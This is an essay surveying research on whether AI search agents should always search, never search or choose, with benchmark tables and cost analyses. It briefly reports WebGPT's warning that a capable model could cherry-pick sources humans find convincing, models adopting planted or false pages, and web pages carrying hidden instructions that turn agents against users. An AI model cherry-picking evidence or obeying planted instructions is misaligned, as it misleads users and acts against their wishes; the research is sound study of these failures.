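Distillation, a common way to improve a small model, trains it to imitate a larger one. Liu and colleagues first trained the 1.7B model on successful examples from the 32B model. This helped only a little, perhaps because the large model sometimes relied on facts the small one had never learned. The researchers then told the models to "act as if you know nothing about the world" and kept only examples in which every piece of information came from a search, discarding any that contained phrases such as "I remember". They call this the Always-Search Policy.

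The scores below measure how closely the words of each answer matched the reference answer, out of 100.

| Qwen3 model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Frames | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, no extra training | 42.3 | 39.8 | 50.6 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.7B, ordinary distillation | 47.9 | 44.1 | 53.2 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| 1.7B, Always-Search Policy | 57.6 | 58.5 | 70.6 | 25.2 | 10.0 |
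| 8B, no extra training | 58.2 | 58.1 | 71.5 | 30.2 | 16.0 |
| 32B, no extra training | 60.3 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 36.6 | 21.0 |

On the first three tests, the small model that always searched roughly matched the 32B model, which is almost five times its size. It came within 3 points of the larger model on two of them, and took about 3 seconds per question instead of 10. It fell behind on the harder tests. On BrowseComp-Plus, it scored no better than the model with ordinary distillation and less than half as high as the 32B model.

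The paper's table shows that the policy improved on ordinary distillation by 9.7 points on HotpotQA. The abstract gives this improvement as 15.3 points, but that is the gain over the model with no extra training. The paper also describes a final round of training on the small model's own successful attempts, but doesn't make clear which of these models received it, so some of the improvement may come from this extra training.

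Liu and colleagues then tested what would happen if the models skipped the searches they seemed least likely to need. They trained a small classifier to estimate, from each model's internal activity, the chance that it could answer a search query from stored knowledge. The models had to answer the queries with the highest estimates without searching, and could search for the rest. The table shows how many points the models lost on HotpotQA as a result. The two small models learned to always search, one by copying examples and the other by making attempts that the large model corrected.

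| Share of searches skipped | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, no extra training | under 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| 1.7B, learned from examples | 1.9 | 4.8 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.7B, learned from corrections | 0.8 | 9.0 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Skipping searches never improved accuracy. The large model could skip a tenth of its searches with almost no loss of accuracy, while the small ones lost around 15 points.

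That 15-point loss is surprisingly large. The small model that learned from examples made about 2.5 searches per question, so skipping 10% of them could affect at most about one question in four. Its score on those questions would have to fall by about 60 points, which is more than its average score. This implies that it got nearly all of them wrong, even though the skipped searches were the ones whose answers it was supposedly most likely to know.

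One likely reason is that the researchers skipped a fixed share of searches, however low the estimates were. The large model had high estimates for more than 40% of its queries. The small models had far fewer high estimates, so their top 10% probably included many facts they didn't know. A stricter cutoff would have reduced accuracy less but also skipped very few searches. The training may also have contributed, since the researchers had just taught these models not to use their stored knowledge. They did not run the test on a 1.7B model without that training.

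This is good evidence for searching every time with small models. It is much weaker evidence for large models, because the 32B model could skip some searches and still perform almost as well, and today's leading models store far more knowledge than it does.

Forcing a search helps only if the model also sticks to what it finds. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), researchers gave models material that covered only part of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the parts the material left out. When the researchers added one sentence telling it to stay within the material, the rate fell to zero.

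### Small talk and facts that nobody has written down

A greeting needs no source, and the GopherCite paper acknowledges that not every claim needs a quotation. Supporters of always searching can exempt turns that don't ask for facts. This gives up the strictest version of the policy but keeps most of the argument for it. An agent can recognise a greeting from what the user said, without knowing which facts it has failed to learn, and Sparrow was already good at this in 2022.

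Some factual claims are harder to support with a quotation because no short passage is enough. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". The claim is easy to believe, but a quotation that proved it would have to list every president's occupations. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly objected that quoting works only when someone has already written the fact down at a suitable level for the reader. The post's author agreed that most of what people want from these models involves explanation or summary, and suggested that for those requests the agent write its own explanation and then check each claim against the sources.

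### Accurate quotations from wrong pages

Agents sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims, but even an accurate, relevant quotation can mislead. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer plausible and supported.

This question came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers to these questions plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative, almost the same as the 21% Gopher scored without search. Menick and colleagues suggest that the format is partly responsible, since an agent that must quote something will struggle if nobody has written a web page denying that Red Bull gives people wings.

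WebGPT did better, with 54% of its answers both true and informative, a higher share than any version of GPT-3 that Nakano and colleagues tested. They think this was because the search engine filtered out some poor sources and because they instructed raters to favour trustworthy ones. WebGPT still quoted some very unreliable pages, one of which led it to say that people can make wishes come true by the power of thought. Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved websites would solve the problem, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every subject.

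*Search, Do not Guess* largely avoids this issue. Its models searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia and were instructed to trust the results. When Liu and colleagues introduced some misleading search results, the small model that always searched lost about 5 points, compared with 15 to 19 for the untrained and ordinarily distilled versions. That is encouraging, but the open web also contains pages written to deceive.

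### Selective quotation

Training an agent to cite evidence that people find convincing may teach it to be convincing at the expense of being fair. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewards a model for cherry-picking references. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted a question's assumptions. In a small experiment with 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, the model seemed to give inaccurate answers more often when the question assumed the false belief. OpenAI expected the problem to grow, writing that "a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick sources it expects humans to find convincing".

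GopherCite's format has a similar weakness, because the model writes its claim first and then chooses a quotation to support it. Menick and colleagues describe an agent that cites a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. The quotation would be accurate, and a rater who saw only that quotation would have good reason to accept the claim. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that the format trained the model to invent persuasive evidence. Irving replied that GopherCite reads the page before it answers, but he agreed that one quotation is never enough.

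Both teams hoped to solve this with debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim. If the first model cited the unreplicated study, the second could quote the failed replications, and the rater would see both.

Developers have since automated much of the raters' work. The training method in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a cited snippet supports each statement, and rewards the agent accordingly. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a complex question into simpler facts and rewards the agent for citing a source for each one and connecting them to the final answer. This handles questions that need more than one quotation, but the judge doesn't see contrary evidence that the agent found and left out.

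## The case for answering without a search

Those who favor answering without a search generally argue that an agent should answer from stored knowledge by default and search only as an exception. Anthropic's sample prompt gives Claude roughly this instruction. Hardly anyone argues that an agent should never search, because training on past text can't supply current news.

Searching for Earth's radius uses extra computing and makes the user wait longer for a number the model can already give correctly. That is a good reason to skip searches that wouldn't change the answer, but not ones that would correct an error. A more serious problem is that searching can make answers less accurate. Web pages can be false, planted or out of date, and a bad page may lead a model to drop an answer it would otherwise have gotten right.

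### Writing a background document instead of finding one

A model may have learned more than its short answers show. In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) replaced search with a method they called GenRead. They asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, to write a background document for each question, then to answer from that document as if it had come from a search engine.

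The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer on three standard sets of factual questions.

| How InstructGPT answered | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, with no document | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| From Google results | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| From its own document | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |

The model's own documents were about as useful as Google's results on the first two sets and more useful on the third. Google's results were slightly more useful on two sets of claims to fact-check. Writing the document added no new information, so the model must have stored facts that it failed to produce when asked directly. Yu and colleagues think writing a passage helps because it resembles the text prediction that models do in training. Current reasoning models also write at length before they answer, so they probably get much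 of this benefit already.

These tests mostly asked about settled facts, which favours stored knowledge. A document written by the model also repeats the model's mistakes. The small Qwen model that named Sergio Leone as the director of *The Great Silence* would presumably have written a background document about Leone. Yu and colleagues improved their results further by combining model-written documents with retrieved ones, which suggests that each kind supplied facts the other lacked.

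### When a false page replaces a correct answer

Researchers measure how often reading a page makes an answer worse by asking a model the same question twice, first alone and then with a document that contains a wrong answer. *HealthContradict* (2025), a biomedical test, defines "vulnerability to misleading context" as the share of initially correct answers that become wrong.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran a test of this kind, *ClashEval*, with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and Olympic records. For each question, they took a page containing the answer and made several altered copies, with errors ranging from slight to absurd. They also counted how often a correct page fixed a wrong stored answer.

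| Model | Adopted the page's false answer when its own was correct | Adopted the page's correct answer when its own was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that models gave up a correct answer over 60% of the time, but only the two OpenAI models reached that rate. Claude Opus, the best model, did so about half as often.

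Absurd errors in a document misled the models less than plausible ones. With no document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but stayed at 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Users are also less likely to notice plausible errors.

Each model in the main test read only one document. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus received four more per question, both followed the false page less often, but their overall accuracy fell.

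Whether searching is worthwhile depends on how often pages are wrong and how much the model already knows. GPT-4o lost 67% of its correct answers when the page was false (61% to the page's answer and 6% to some other answer) and adopted the right answer 90% of the time when only the page was correct. Suppose that a model with these habits knows a share *k* of the answers, that a share *p* of pages are right, and that pages are equally reliable whether or not the model knows the answer. If searching changes nothing when the page and the model are both right or both wrong, it improves accuracy when

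0.90 × (1 − *k*) × *p* > 0.67 × *k* × (1 − *p*)

A model that knows 75% of the answers gains from searching if more than about 69% of pages are right. For a model that knows 95%, the threshold is about 93%. Answering from memory is therefore a sensible default on subjects the model knows very well, but a poor one on obscure companies, where GPT-5 missed a quarter of Kale's questions.

### Newer models also defer to what they read

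Newer models still repeat false information from their prompts by default. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 questions, for instance one that named the wrong director of a film. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 99% of the time.

Those figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. In another version, the prompt included the answer the model had given earlier without a document. Where that answer was correct, GPT-5.5 still switched to the false one 98% of the time, Claude 93% and Llama 4 Maverick 57%. The models kept their earlier answer more often when it appeared as a real turn in the conversation, especially on famous subjects, but GPT-5.5 and Claude still switched on about 71% of the best-known items.

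Jeripity Venkata then told the models that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge. On 100 of the questions, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. The instruction worked less well on Llama and DeepSeek V3, which followed the false sentence 51% and 71% of the time. The leading models could evidently resist a false statement, but they did so reliably only when told to.

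Every sentence in this test was false, so the results don't show how many true ones the models would also have rejected. If a developer told an agent in every prompt to prefer its own knowledge, the agent might ignore an accurate page about a newly appointed chief executive.

The test also differs from a web search because the false sentence came with no source, so a model could reasonably treat it as something the user wanted it to assume. Jeripity Venkata warns that results from artificial conflicts like these do not reliably carry over to real systems.

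### Reading a page without forgetting what the model knew

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) compared methods that trust supplied facts with methods that rely on memory. They asked each question several times, changing only the supplied facts, which came from the Wikidata database. A method's score was the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer counted as zero.

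With a Qwen3.5 model, methods that followed the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. GenRead, which ignores the supplied facts, scored close to zero in both cases because the model's stored answers were wrong about as often as they were right.

If a share *p* of the supplied facts is right, a method that never changes its approach has an expected score of

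*S*(*p*) = *p* × *S*(right) + (1 − *p*) × *S*(wrong)

The line for following the facts runs straight between the method's two scores and crosses GenRead's line when about half the facts are right. This model would do better to follow what it reads above that point and ignore it below. Pham and Tran object both to always trusting the source and to always trusting memory because no fixed rule is best everywhere.

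Pham and Tran also reran ClashEval, with false information in 89% of the documents. With a small Llama model, GenRead scored −9.5 and their own method scored −29.1. GenRead did better because it ignored the documents and declined to answer 62% of the questions. On the unaltered documents, it scored 54 points lower than their method. GenRead's win supports relying on stored knowledge only if most of the pages a search finds are false.

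Pham and Tran's method tries to use both the supplied facts and what the model learned in training. Before answering, the model writes notes that confirm, contradict or add to the supplied facts. It writes these notes six times, because guesses tend to vary more between attempts than things it has learned. A small trained program estimates how reliable each note is. Another program weighs the possible answers, taking into account the source's usual accuracy, and declines to answer if none is more likely right than wrong.

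On questions that Qwen could answer correctly by itself, it gave the right answer only 8% of the time when shown wrong facts, but 67% of the time with the notes. The smaller Llama model improved from 12% to 32%. This weakens the accuracy argument against searching, because an agent that writes down what it knows can often keep its correct answer after reading a bad page.

The method can't help a model that has little relevant knowledge. On questions about housing law, where the stored answers were wrong 60% of the time, Qwen scored 2.0 with the full method and 11.4 when it only read the documents.

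### False, planted and outdated pages

Pham and Tran recount that in May 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. The system had accurately repeated a joke from a forum thread and a satirical article. Outdated pages also cause errors. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) describes how Microsoft's Copilot, asked about bird flu, used a BBC article from 2006 to report that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

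Some people publish false pages so that AI systems will find them. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, says that Russia's Pravda network exists to "infect" AI models. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), ten chatbots repeated the network's claims or did not respond 24% of the time. Pages can also contain hidden or visible instructions for the agent, which may lead it to act against the user's wishes.

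Planted pages probably work best on subjects that few reliable sites cover. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

It is harder to say whether search makes answers more harmful overall. ClashEval counts a wrong drug dose and a wrong Olympic record as the same kind of error, so its results don't show how harmful the errors are. The Sparrow study did not determine whether search makes medical advice more harmful.

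### NewsGuard's figures before and after live search

The best-known evidence that search made chatbots worse comes from NewsGuard, which regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims circulating in the news. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard attributes the increase to live web search, which it says led chatbots to stop declining questions and to rely on a "polluted online information ecosystem".

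The figures look different when they include refusals. In August 2024 the chatbots gave no answer 31% of the time, and a year later they always answered. In a press release, NewsGuard (2025) reports that false answers and refusals together fell from 49% to 35%. By subtraction, the share of responses that correctly debunked the claim rose from 51% to 65%.

| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Debunked the claim |
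|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Users received more correct answers and more false ones. False answers rose partly because chatbots answered more often. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, much less than the increase in the headline. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse it is to be misled than to get no answer.

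The comparison can't show how much of the change was due to search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had given chatbots web access and also made them more likely to answer. The underlying models and the news had also changed. To isolate the effect of search, NewsGuard would have had to test the same models on the same claims with search on and off.

Some of the chatbots could already search in 2024, when Wu and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity used web results. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity repeated none of NewsGuard's false claims in 2024 and 46% of them in August 2025. The addition of search can't explain that increase, because Perplexity was already a search product.

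The results also vary widely from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the false-answer rate at 20%, one month before the 35% figure. The July audit covered eleven chatbots and the August audit ten, but the 15-point rise in one month is nearly as large as the 17-point rise over the year. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), eleven chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time. That audit used only ten false claims, so one or two particularly successful hoaxes could change the average substantially.

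A more recent audit by Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, is less useful for judging search. In August, the charity listed 33 major mistakes that chatbots made about false or misleading content before it published its fact checks, and 6 they made afterwards. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate to compare with NewsGuard's. Most of the mistakes concerned images and videos, which a model can misjudge without reading any false page. OpenAI and Google also objected to Full Fact's use of their APIs for the tests.

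In one of the six later mistakes, Grok described the power-plant picture as real even though Full Fact had already published a correction. An agent that found and believed the correction would have avoided the error, so the error is a weak argument for searching less.

### Recent facts and answers nobody can check

The experiments on conflicting answers mostly use questions about settled facts, which a model may well answer correctly from memory, while the audits use questions about recent news, which it often can't. An agent that doesn't search has to decline or guess on those questions, so the audits support declining more often rather than trusting stored knowledge.

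NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) shows what search can add. With NewsGuard's help, NPR asked six chatbots with web access about 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June 2026, all six rejected the premise. Overall, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood.

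Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from BBC stories published the same day. The best three answered more than 93% correctly. A model limited to stored knowledge would have had to guess most of the answers. Over 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found no relevant page or relied on a page about something slightly different. When it found the right page, it almost always answered correctly.

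Search was much less reliable when the question contained a mistake. Changing one detail to make the premise false reduced the accuracy of four leading models to between 19% and 70%. This is a serious weakness because people often misremember names and events, but an agent without search would be even less likely to notice a mistake in a question about that morning's news.

The other objection is that an answer from stored knowledge gives the user nothing to check, whether the fact is old or new. GenRead's background document comes from the same model as the answer, so it can contain the same mistake, even though it may look like a source.

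People who favour stored knowledge can accept all this and still object to searching for the radius of Earth. But the agent must then recognise which questions do need a search, which is difficult when a fact has changed since training. Full Fact's list of mistakes includes Grok's statement that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. If Grok was relying on training data from before he took office, that data would not have shown that the answer had changed.

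## The case for letting the agent choose, and how it chooses

A search would have corrected Grok on the mayor of New York, but it adds little to an answer about the radius of Earth. Supporters of self-selected search think no fixed policy suits both questions, so the agent should decide on each turn whether a search is worthwhile.

### When a search is worth its cost

Let p_memory be the chance that the agent answers correctly from stored knowledge, and p_search the chance that it answers correctly after a search. *V* is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and *c* is the cost of searching, including the delay. The agent should search when

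(p_search − p_memory) × *V* > *c*

Suppose a right answer is worth 20 cents more than a wrong one and a search costs 2 cents. The model is 95% sure of Earth's radius, and a search would raise its chance of being right to 97%. That improvement is worth 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 cents, less than the search costs, so the agent should answer directly. The model is only 40% sure who ran a mid-sized firm in 2013, and a search would raise its chance of being right to 85%. That is worth 0.45 × 20 = 9 cents, more than the search costs, so the agent should search.

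Higher stakes can justify a search even when the agent is fairly sure of its answer. If it is 95% sure of a drug dose, and a right answer is worth $5 more than a wrong one, the same 2-point improvement is worth 10 cents. But if poor pages would lower its chance of being right to 92%, the agent shouldn't search, however high the stakes are.

Suppose 70 of 100 questions are like the one about Earth's radius and 30 are like the one about the firm, with the original values of 20 cents and 2 cents.

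| Policy | Expected right answers | Searches | Value after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 93.4 | 100 | $16.68 |
| Never search | 78.5 | 0 | $15.70 |
| Follow the rule perfectly | 92.0 | 30 | $17.80 |

The agent that follows the rule gets slightly fewer answers right than the one that always searches, but it makes 70 fewer searches. In this example, always searching is still the better choice for a developer who cares only about accuracy.

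The rule also leaves out the benefit of showing a source. Sparrow's designers wanted users to be able to check factual answers, so they would add the value of the evidence to the left side. If a citation is worth 3 cents to the user, a 2-cent search is justified even for a question about the radius of Earth.

### What a bad estimate costs

An agent has to estimate both probabilities before it searches. Suppose it is 90% sure who ran the firm, but its real chance of being right is 40%. It will expect a search to make its answer worse, so it won't search. That saves 2 cents but gives up an improvement worth 9 cents, a net loss of 7 cents. If it underestimates its knowledge of Earth's radius and searches needlessly, it loses only 1.6 cents.

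The perfect chooser's lead over always searching is $1.12 in this example, so 16 missed searches among the 30 questions about firms would erase it.

The estimates can be rough, as long as they fall on the right side of the threshold. For the firm, searching is worthwhile whenever p_memory is below 75%, so an agent that estimates it at 20% makes the same choice as one that estimates it at 60%.

p_search may be harder to estimate, because the agent has to predict how useful the pages will be before reading them. If the agent expects an 85% chance of a right answer but planted pages reduce the real chance to 45%, it pays 2 cents for an improvement worth 1 cent. Most of the methods below focus on whether the model needs help and largely assume that a search would provide it.

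### Learning from labelled examples

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) built the choice into LaMDA, a Google dialogue model. LaMDA first drafts a reply from stored knowledge. It then writes a line addressed either to the user or to a set of tools that includes a search system. If it addresses the tools, they return a result, and LaMDA decides again whether to search or reply. In one example, a user asks for the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age. LaMDA drafts "31", sends the tools a query, receives "35" and corrects the draft.

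LaMDA learned this by imitating the searches and corrections of paid workers, who checked its statements and looked up any factual claim that went beyond common sense.

SeeKeR, Meta's first version of this approach, always searches. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022) describes how it writes a search query, produces a relevant piece of knowledge from the results and uses that to write its reply. Before writing a query, Meta's later system, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), reads the user's latest turn and outputs an instruction to search or not to search.

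*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) let developers adjust the choice. The researchers added special markers to the model's vocabulary, including one that means "retrieve". GPT-4 labelled examples of where retrieval would help, and the researchers trained a smaller model on these labels, then used it to insert the markers throughout a large training set. The final model learned from this set to write the markers along with ordinary text.

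When Self-RAG answers a question, a program compares the model's probabilities for "retrieve" and "no retrieval". If the share for "retrieve" exceeds a threshold, the program fetches several passages. The model writes a continuation from each passage, then uses further markers to help choose the continuation that its passage best supports. Lowering the threshold makes the model search more often without retraining, so a developer could set it low for medical questions and high for casual ones. Sparrow's "choose search" was similar, but it followed whichever label was more likely.

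The labels are the weak point of all these methods. LaMDA's workers labeled whether a claim needed checking, and GPT-4 labeled whether a passage would help, but neither tested what the model being trained could already answer. A model can therefore learn to search for facts it could recall on its own, and not to search for facts that GPT-4 can recall but it can't.

### Searching when a draft looks uncertain

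*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, a method that uses the model's probabilities to determine when to search. The model drafts one sentence at a time. If every word in the draft has a probability above a set threshold, the program keeps the sentence. Otherwise, the program searches and the model rewrites the sentence using the results.

For example, a model writing about Joe Biden drafts a sentence saying he attended the University of Pennsylvania and earned a law degree there. The university and the degree have low probabilities, so the program removes them from the query, or turns them into questions, to avoid searching for the model's own mistake. It then retrieves a page about Biden's education.

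FLARE can search partway through a long answer, when a doubtful claim first appears. It can also skip the search for sentences the model is sure of, which sometimes improves accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when FLARE searched for more than about half of the sentences.

A low probability doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact. The model may be equally likely to write that a tower "is" or "stands" 310 metres high, which lowers the probability of both words even if it assigns a high probability to the height. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the model assigns a high probability to a false name, FLARE keeps the sentence without searching.

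### Judging by the question

An agent can also decide whether to search before it writes anything. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) studied whether the popularity of a question's subject predicts when a search will help. They created PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views.

Models answered questions about popular subjects much better than those about obscure ones, and increasing model size improved accuracy mainly on popular subjects. Retrieved passages helped most with obscure subjects but could reduce accuracy on popular ones. On about 10% of the questions, GPT-3 was right without retrieval but wrong with it.

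Mallen and colleagues turned this into a simple policy. For each type of question, such as who directed a film, they used separate questions to find the popularity level below which retrieval improved accuracy. The agent searched for subjects below that level and relied on the model for the rest. The best version, which used retrieval for obscure subjects and GenRead's model-written documents for popular ones, scored 46.5%, about 5 points above any method that treated every question the same way.

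A subject's popularity is a reasonable guide to whether a model has learned a settled fact about it, but a poor guide to whether that fact has changed. Zohran Mamdani is a famous politician, so under this policy Grok would probably have answered from stored knowledge.

*Adaptive-RAG*, by Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024), replaces the popularity cutoff with a small classifier that reads the question and chooses between answering directly, searching once and searching repeatedly. To create its training labels, the researchers tried all three approaches on each question and recorded the simplest one that produced a right answer. If none did, they labeled the question according to whether it came from a dataset designed to need one fact or several.

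These labels reflect what the answering model can do, which is an improvement on asking GPT-4. But a new model will know different facts, so a developer who replaces the model should also relabel the questions and retrain the classifier.

### Rewarding right answers and charging for searches

Reinforcement learning can work without labels, because the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model by having it play a question-answering game with copies of itself.

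One copy receives a question but can't search, so it asks two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. Each helper either searches or relies on stored knowledge, then presents its reply as an answer or marks it as a guess. The asker reads both replies and gives a final answer.

All three copies share one reward, which measures how closely the words of the final answer match the reference answer, minus a small penalty, δ, for each search. In the paper's example, the question is where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. One helper searches and answers that it came from the Forges de Pompey in France. The other doesn't search and answers Australia, but marks this as a guess. The asker chooses the French ironworks, and all three copies benefit. If the second helper had presented Australia as a definite answer, the asker might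 have chosen it, and all three would have lost the reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues analysed a simplified version of this game. A helper is right with probability α if it searches and β if it guesses, and a right final answer earns 1. If the other helper guesses, searching earns an expected α − δ and guessing earns β. Searching therefore pays only when

α > β + δ

This is the decision rule from earlier, with *V* equal to 1 and *c* equal to δ.

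If two helpers both search, the asker has to pick between their answers at random, so the helper with the worse tool should guess instead and let the asker use the other's answer. But if both tools are useful and almost equally good, the game has two stable outcomes, and in one of them only the helper with the worse tool searches. The researchers therefore gave the helpers very different collections to search, so that one tool would usually be clearly better.

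For each question, they ran the game 32 times and grouped the runs by their sequence of actions. They found the sequence with the highest average reward, then trained the model on the best run that used that sequence. Averaging makes the model less likely to learn from a lucky guess. They repeated this for three rounds, and the model searched less often after each one.

The researchers then tested the model alone. The table shows its scores out of 100 when it could search Wikipedia, alongside those of the original model, which had only instructions and examples of each action.

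| Test | Original model: score | Original model: searched | After the game: score | After the game: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 42.3 | 97% | 53.8 | 18% |
| PopQA (less popular subjects) | 33.8 | over 99% | 32.1 | 48% |
| Natural Questions (mostly common subjects) | 40.7 | 98% | 40.4 | 21% |
| EntityQuestions (many rare subjects) | 52.1 | 99% | 43.4 | 36% |

The trained model made far fewer searches on the biomedical questions, for which Wikipedia was a poor source, and scored 11.5 points higher. It skipped about four in five searches on Natural Questions with almost no drop in score. But on EntityQuestions, which it had not seen in training, it skipped many searches that would have helped and scored nearly 9 points lower.

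Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the cost of searching. On EntityQuestions, the original model made about 63 more searches per 100 questions than the trained model and scored 8.7 points higher, or roughly 0.14 points per extra search. If we treat a point as one right answer in 100, searching almost every time is better when a search costs less than about 14% of the value of a right answer. The same calculation gives about 3% for PopQA and under 1% for Natural Questions. At the 10% used in the example above, the trained model's choices would be better on PopQA and Natural Questions but worse on EntityQuestions. These figures are rough because training may also have changed how well the model answers.

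Eisenstein and colleagues ran another test that removed this complication. They ranked questions by how likely each model was to search, allowed searches only for the top-ranked questions, and had the original model write every answer. The original model's ranking was barely better than a random order at identifying where searching would help, while the trained model's ranking was much better.

They also trained a version directly on labels showing which action had worked, as the example-based methods do. It searched on only 13% of EntityQuestions and scored 37.3, about 6 points below the model trained through the game. The labels were matched to the model's own abilities, but the search habit it learned from them transferred badly to new questions. The study used one fairly small model and short factual questions, so a leading model might behave differently.

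### If only the answer counts, searches are free

Many developers train search agents on final answers alone. In *Search-R1*, for instance, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for matching the reference answer and did not penalize searches. The main objection to leaving the choice to such an agent is that its training gives it no reason to stop searching. In the decision rule, *c* is zero, so even a tiny improvement justifies another search, and a search that changes nothing does not lower the reward.

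This kind of training can still discourage searches that make answers worse. The BioASQ scores suggest that a model that kept consulting Wikipedia on biomedical questions would lose reward. But if a model trains on a collection of accurate pages, searching will rarely make its answers worse, so training will do little to teach it when not to search.

Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2025) write in *Think Before You Retrieve* that rewards based only on the final answer are simple but sparse, since the model gets no feedback on its individual steps. They note that other researchers have added step-level feedback, partly to reduce excessive searching. Their own system, Orion, scores every query by its similarity to the retrieved document and the rank of the best match. This teaches small models to refine a query or abandon an unpromising one. It doesn't teach them when to rely on stored knowledge,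 because Orion searches on every turn until it finds the target document or reaches five turns.

The more direct answer to the objection is to penalize each search, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, but the penalty has to be about right. If the reward for a right answer is 1 and the penalty for each search is 0.5, the model shouldn't look up who ran the firm, because the search raises its chance of being right by only 0.45. If the penalty is 0.001, the model should look up even Earth's radius.

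A fixed penalty per search also gives a wrong answer a higher score if the model didn't search, so a model that struggles with hard questions may learn to guess. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by multiplying the reward for a right answer by a score for efficient tool use, so a wrong answer earns nothing however few searches the model made. They report up to about 70% fewer tool calls with similar accuracy.

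Eisenstein and colleagues kept the penalty for searching low, so that it would matter mainly when comparing runs with equally good answers. This should have discouraged only searches that made little difference. But on EntityQuestions, where the questions differed from those in training, the trained model still skipped useful searches.

So the objection is right about a flaw in one way of training, but developers can fix that flaw. The fix still assigns the same value to every right answer, though a user checking a drug dose should want more searching than one settling a pub quiz question. Developers can account for this difference with written guidance.

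### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec is organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An agent could satisfy it by searching or by admitting that it isn't sure.

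OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an earlier revision, from August, that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In Stanford HAI's test on the day's news, chatbots with search did worst on false premises.

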